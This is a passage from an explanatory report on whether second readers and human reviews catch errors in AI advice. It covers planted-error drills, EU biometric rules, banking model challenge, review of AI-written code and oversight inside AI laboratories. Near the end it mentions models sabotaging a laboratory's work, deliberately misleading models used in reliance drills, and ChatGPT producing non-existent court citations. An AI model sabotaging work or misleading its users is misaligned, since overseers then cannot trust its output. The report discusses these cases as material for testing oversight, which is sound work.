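| Price well below the other bids | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Stable prices for existing customers | +1 | −2 | +1 |
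| New factory last year | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Valid safety certificate | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total contradictions | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The certificate fits all three accounts, so the hospital can ignore it. Nothing contradicts the account in which deliveries get worse, so the hospital would prefer that explanation and have reason to check A's recent delivery records.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the method. An explanation can go uncontradicted because nobody has yet looked for evidence against it. The method also leaves out how common each outcome is. If nine out of ten suppliers that move factories go on delivering as reliably as before, A probably will too, whatever the totals in the table.

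Both the comparison and the base rate would have been useful in the British Post Office scandal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. A shortfall in the system's records fits theft and a software fault equally well, so it could not show which had happened. It was also very unlikely that so many postmasters had turned to crime. Someone looking at one branch at a time could miss that, so a red team should sometimes review a system's recommendations in bulk.

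Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use this method, after half a day's training, or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers calculated that the most likely tribe had a probability of 46% and the next most likely 31%.

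ACH made no visible difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 analysts who used it chose the most likely tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. With so few analysts, though, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29. The method changed how people worked much more clearly:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
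| Tested whether a change in assumptions would alter the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH users were much more likely to test their conclusions, which is one of the three things a red team should do with the glove contract, but they mostly ignored the population shares. Only five followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most of the others sensibly counted supporting evidence too, so the experiment tested ACH as trained people use it, which is what an organisation considering the method needs to know.

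Dhami and colleagues found little support for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in earlier research. In an experiment by Lehner and colleagues with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts. Other studies were similarly small or lacked a suitable comparison group. None of the studies Dhami and colleagues describe involved AI advice. A committee can still use the table of explanations and evidence to see what to investigate next, but it should not base its decision on the column totals.

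Software could help fill in such a table, in line with Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, which *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) recommends but does not test. If the model that ranked the suppliers also rates the evidence, it may well repeat its mistakes.

### An independent team

An organisation can also give the case to people who had no part in the provisional decision. The hospital might ask two buyers from another department to do the following:

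1. Study the original bids without seeing the AI's ranking or the committee's choice.
2. Write down their own ranking, the main reasons for it and any facts they would want but do not have.
3. Read the AI's recommendation and identify exactly where they differ from it.
4. Put the strongest case against the committee's choice, even if they ended up agreeing with it.
5. Receive a written answer to each objection before the committee signs.

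Steps 1 and 2 make this a blinded second reading, so the committee can see whether the team disagreed before it had to.

None of the experiments on premortems, assumption checks or ACH tested a team like this. Sincere disagreement helped in the pilot-selection task, which gives some reason for optimism. But the second team argues from the same evidence, so if the bids don't mention the new factory, reading them more carefully won't reveal it. The team's list of missing facts may therefore be the most valuable thing it produces.

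### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test any of these checks by giving reviewers cases whose answers it already knows. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Cymek explains that people tend to miss things they rarely see, so adding fake threats should help screeners find real ones by making threats less rare.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose the same idea for AI advice. In a "reliance drill", an investigator secretly puts mistakes into the advice and records whether the user rejects them. The investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. For example, Hunter and colleagues told a small OpenAI model to give a convincing false answer to a medical question that it normally got right. They compare the drills to the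 fake scam emails companies send their staff. They do not report testing the drills.

As they describe it, a user passes by spotting every mistake, so someone who rejected all advice would pass. To measure both rates that matter, an organisation also has to include recommendations it knows to be right, as the writing experiment did with its two sound plans. Old cases with known outcomes are a good source.

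Suppose the hospital tests its reviewers on 200 old yes/no recommendations, 40 wrong and 160 right. The reviewers reverse 24 of the wrong ones and eight of the right ones:

correction rate = 24 / 40 = 60%

false overturn rate = 8 / 160 = 5%

Accepting every recommendation would have given 160 correct decisions, or 80%, and the review raised that to 176, or 88%. But the hospital deliberately included many more errors than the system normally makes. If the live system is right 90% of the time, the same two rates would raise accuracy to only 91.5%. If it is right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy to about 93.3%. The hospital should therefore use the two rates, not the overall gain, to estimate how the review would affect live decisions.

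Even with 200 cases, the actual rate of false overturns could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, and at 90% accuracy the check stops helping at 6.7%. The hospital would need to include many more correct recommendations in the test to be sure whether the check helps, which is a strong argument for reusing old cases instead of writing new ones.

A missed error doesn't always indicate over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. If reviewers miss the same fault when they work without AI, the case may just be difficult. The hospital could give some reviewers the bids without the recommendation, to see how many of the missed faults the advice causes. It could also randomly assign the test cases to different methods, such as a premortem or an assumption check, and compare their rates.

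### What can go wrong with planted errors

Planted errors may be unlike real ones, because a model told to mislead can make mistakes that are more blatant or more persuasive than its accidental ones. Mistakes the system has actually made are better test material. They should include omissions, such as a good bidder it never shortlisted, since reviewers seem to find these harder to catch than false alarms.

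Reviewers may also learn the pattern of the tests. If every planted error is an altered price, or the tests always arrive at the end of the month, reviewers will get better at spotting tests but not at judging suppliers. The organisation can vary the type and timing of the errors and retire cases that staff have discussed. If tests are frequent, reviewers will expect many errors and look harder, so their scores may overstate how well they do when real errors are rare.

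The most serious risk is that a planted error stays in live work. An airport screener who misses a fake weapon lets through a harmless bag, but a committee that misses a planted error might sign a contract based on it, and a doctor might treat a patient wrongly. Hunter and colleagues advise organisations to run drills in a separate training environment if they cannot be sure of stopping a drill before someone acts on the error. They would never allow drills in live operations in a field such as nuclear command. Elsewhere, an organisation should log each planted error, make someone responsible for removing it and block any action on the case until that person has done so.

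Staff may also resent being tricked, start rejecting sound advice or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the drill's purpose afterwards and watching for damage to morale. Reviewers should also see which correct recommendations they rejected. If they hear only about the errors they missed, they will learn to object more often, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad.

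## Where laws, companies and AI laboratories require a second check

A hospital that tests its reviewers with planted errors learns how often they correct bad advice and how often they wrongly change good advice. The laws and workplace routines that call for a second check seldom produce either figure. They also differ widely in what the second person sees and whether that person can stop a decision.

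### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is an unusually explicit rule about second readers. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database of known people. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras flag a visitor as banned, two people have to check the match before anyone turns the visitor away.

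Either checker can therefore block the decision. This stops more false matches than a single checker would if the two tend to make different mistakes, but it also blocks more true matches. The rule doesn't help when the software fails to recognise someone, because there is no match to confirm.

The European Union's *Recital 73*, which explains the rule, allows a fairly weak check. The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. Automatic log entries showing that each of them verified the match may be enough. The recital does not require blinding, so the second person may know that a colleague has already confirmed the match. It also does not require anyone to count how often the second person disagrees, although the logs would make that easy.

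The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. It does not apply in these fields if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rule will cover a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly, so a stadium that installs its cameras before then and does not significantly change the system's design may never need a second checker. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

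Inspectors will then need a way to tell a real check from a nominal one. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in many different settings. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the log contains two names, but would have to include some false matches in a test to find out whether the second person ever stops one.

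### A line-up in Detroit and a filing in New York

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how little a second opinion can add. After a thief stole watches from a shop in 2018, face-recognition software matched a still from the security video to an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Detectives put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked out Williams, who was innocent, and police arrested him in January 2020.

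The contractor was in effect a second reader, but she had only the same video that the software had used to pick out Williams. Anyone who looked enough like the man in it to produce a false match had a good chance of misleading her too. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence, such as something that places the suspect near the shop.

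In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting filing cited court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca was the second reader and could have stopped the filing by refusing to sign it. He told the court that he had read it for flow and grammar. He could have looked up the cases but signed without doing so. The airline's lawyers exposed the problem when they could not find the cases. They had a strong reason to check, since every citation they could discredit helped their client.

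Both cases became famous because the check failed. A colleague who catches a false citation doesn't make the news, so we can't infer from these cases how often second reviews succeed. They do show that an organisation should specify what the second person has to examine, for example by telling them to "open every cited case" rather than "review the filing".

### What a checker needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why human checks on automated decisions often fail. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues:

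- The system gives the person a way to intervene and override it.
- The person has the information needed to judge its output.
- The person has real freedom to overrule it.
- The person has "fitting intentions", which means actually trying to prevent harm.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

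Human review failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, mainly because staff had little incentive to do it carefully. Software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when they did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. A second reviewer with the same targets would probably have added another signature but corrected few notices.

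Employees may also share their employer's priorities even when they have no targets to meet. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests a reason to use a checker from outside the organisation when outsiders would bear the harm.

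The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. That is a sensible default, because an organisation that expects staff to catch mistakes may test the system less carefully. The four conditions rest mostly on cases that went wrong. They are plausible minimum requirements, but meeting all four would not guarantee a good correction rate. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong grades even though they could see every mammogram and were free to disagree.

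### Does a human check give false assurance?

Green (2022) makes a more fundamental objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. EU data protection law, for instance, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State requires a person to meaningfully review some high-impact decisions in which agencies use face recognition.

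Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He concludes that the policies make things worse in one respect, because a promise of human review makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable. The agency and the vendor can then blame the front-line official when something goes wrong.

He wants an agency to justify in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that any human check on it works. The public would have to review and approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. In his view, adding a reviewer does not justify using a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. He does not conclude that governments should never use algorithms, or that they should let algorithms decide alone.

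One could reply that an unreliable check can still be worth having. A reviewer who catches 30% of a system's errors is a poor safeguard, but may still help if they rarely overturn correct recommendations. The breast-screening arbitrators described earlier removed many false alarms. Green could accept this, because his main complaint is that governments adopt systems they would otherwise reject because they expect staff to review the recommendations. An agency can avoid that mistake by first deciding whether the system is good enough without corrections from staff.

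Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of human oversight. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies two more in the literature. Oversight makes a person accountable where an AI system cannot be held liable, and it allows for empathy and individual circumstances. The article concludes that the Act only partly implements these aims. The point about circumstances is persuasive, since a benefits officer may learn in conversation why a claimant missed an appointment. Accountability is a weaker defence, because it is unfair to hold officials responsible for errors they had neither the time nor the information to find.

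The EDPS takes a middle position, accepting that oversight is often symbolic but setting out how to improve it. In practice, Green differs in that he would require an agency to show beforehand that its reviewers are effective, whereas most current policies let the agency assume this until a scandal suggests otherwise. A trial that measures correction and false overturn rates would be a good way to test it.

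### Effective challenge in banking

American bank regulators have long expected someone to contest the statistical models that banks use. They call this "effective challenge", a term from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea and defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. Challengers need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

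Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default. A specialist from outside the development team notices that all the data come from years when interest rates were low. If she has the standing the guidance describes, she can get the developers to adjust the model or limit its use. A devil's advocate in a lending meeting can raise the same concern, but may not be able to get anyone to act on it.

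However, she checks the model, and nobody has to check each loan. She examines the model's assumptions, data and test results, generally before the bank first uses it. If a loan officer later accepts a bad recommendation, her work helps only if she foresaw that kind of error. In this respect, effective challenge is more like testing an AI model than like a second reading or a decision red team.

The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. Most second checks are measured less than this, but the analysis evaluates the model rather than the challengers, so it would not show how many faults they missed or how many sound models they delayed.

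The revised guidance is not enforceable, so regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators say they excluded these systems because they are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts a bank's loan assessments.

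The Federal Reserve expects banks to rely on their own risk management for generative and agentic AI. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the agencies have promised to ask for information about how banks use these systems "in the near future". Until they do more, a bank that wants effective challenge of its language models has to design that process itself.

### Code review under pressure

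Software developers have used second readers for decades. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which shows the proposed changes line by line. A colleague usually reads it and can approve it, comment or ask for revisions before anyone merges the changes into the program. AI tools now write many of these changes, so the colleague is often checking AI-written code under time pressure.

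*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

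The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled too. The added ones were larger, so the amount of code to read probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, which don't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

Yet the company did not reverse a larger share of changes after merging them, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, because a large amount of obviously broken code would probably have shown up in these measures. But the company was enthusiastic about AI tools and budgeted generously for them, so He and colleagues regard the gains in output as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

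### What a flat revert rate can hide

Developers reverse, or "revert", a change only after someone notices a problem. The revert rate therefore depends on how many changes are faulty, how many faults reviewers stop, and how many of the remaining faults someone later finds. The invented figures below show three months with the same revert rate.

| | Before AI | With AI: better code, weaker review | With AI: equally good code, weaker review, fewer faults noticed |
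|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Faults that reviewers stop | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Faults that developers later revert | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Faults still in the program | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Reverts as a share of changes submitted | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the middle column, AI writes code with half the fault rate, so weaker review does little harm. In the last column, reviewers catch a much smaller share of faults, and six times as many remain in the program as before. A manager who saw only the bottom row could not tell these two cases apart. The number of reverts doubles even in the middle column, because the revert rate applies to twice as many changes.

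Some faults, such as security holes, can also go unnoticed for years, and developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and his colleagues counted later fixes as well, which helps, but this still misses faults that nobody has found. The company could measure how well reviewers catch faults by planting known ones in a test copy of the program.

### What open-source projects add

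By one basic measure, public software projects have become more careful with AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% early in its study period to about 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed at about 14%.

The study also suggests that projects choose which agent-written changes to review according to risk. Projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes varied only from 8% to 14%. Focusing review on riskier work is sensible, but skipping it for tests is questionable. Developers rely on tests to catch faults in other code, so a bad test that nobody reads can weaken many later checks.

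Speed is another imperfect sign of how carefully people review. The same study found that agent-written pull requests had a shorter median time to merging than human-written ones in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that they were faster on average for every agent it examined, yet four of the five agents' pull requests drew more comments than people's. The paper interprets the extra comments as a sign that reviewers engage more actively. That may be right, but automated reviewers can also leave comments, and they left about half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied.

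AI can also be the second reader. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed. At any given moment, human-written pull requests with a Copilot review were about 4% more likely to be merged than pull requests without one, while bot-written ones with a review were 21.5% less likely. The study treats merging as a rough sign of quality. But a low merge rate can mean that reviewers caught bad code, rejected good code or did not get to the code at all, so the merge rate does not show whether Copilot's reviews led to better decisions.

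### Review inside AI laboratories

AI companies face the same problem with the code and experiments behind their next models. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A flaw in a model's training may be hard to detect later, and fixing it can mean retraining the model.

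Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy produced. The copy doing the reading is a second reader of sorts, but it is likely to make many of the same mistakes as the first.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created the coding tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive are the main guardrails, and people step in only for exceptions. He said Anthropic was at that stage and was pushing towards one in which AI starts most of the agents itself. Bodkin and colleagues selected these statements by individuals to support their own proposal. The statements show that some staff have stopped reading code closely, but not how common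 this is or whether more errors get through.

Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. In such work, Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person can block the work but does not have to understand it. OpenAI publishes figures on how often people have to intervene in agents' tasks. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures do not distinguish people who understood the code from people who only saw that the result was wrong. Neither company has said at what level of any of these figures it would slow down.

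OpenAI and Anthropic have also assigned people to challenge findings about the risks of their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave this job to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards and made recommendations to the company's leaders, who made the decisions. In the same year, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with critical reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR, an independent evaluator. METR broadly accepted the report's conclusion but disagreed with parts of its reasoning. Because the disagreement was published, outsiders can judge whether Anthropic answered it, which they can't do when an adviser objects in private.

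### Pledges and proposals

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. By early October both pledges were less than a month old, too recent to judge by results. Their value will depend on details such as whether the evaluators can read internal code, interview staff and publish without permission, and whether anyone has to stop when they object.

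Bodkin and colleagues propose a specific job for such evaluators, which they call a comprehension audit:

1. Independent auditors follow the laboratory's work and pick an important contribution, such as a new training method or the conclusions of an experiment.
2. They study it, then question the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI.
3. They grade the answers. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done. It needs good familiarity with the results, but does not have to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.
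4. If the team fails, it stops developing the contribution and holds back any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. It can appeal.
5. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release work and has to withdraw affected releases.

Unlike most of the checks described here, this one would include a power to block that everyone had agreed to in advance. The auditors would check only a sample of the work, which could keep the cost modest. But no laboratory is known to have adopted the proposal, and nobody has shown that it reduces errors.

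Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make staff check more carefully. They cite the flight-simulation experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, but it is weak support because making pilots accountable had no significant effect. The control-room experiments are more encouraging, but participants in those expected individual feedback. The audits would grade a team collectively, so a member could still rely on a colleague's understanding.

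A team can also understand its code and still miss a flaw in it. Chan and colleagues have proposed "oversight red-teaming", which would test for this more directly. For example, a laboratory would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether the laboratory's usual oversight caught it. The proposal focuses on automated oversight, but a laboratory could run the same exercise on its human reviewers.
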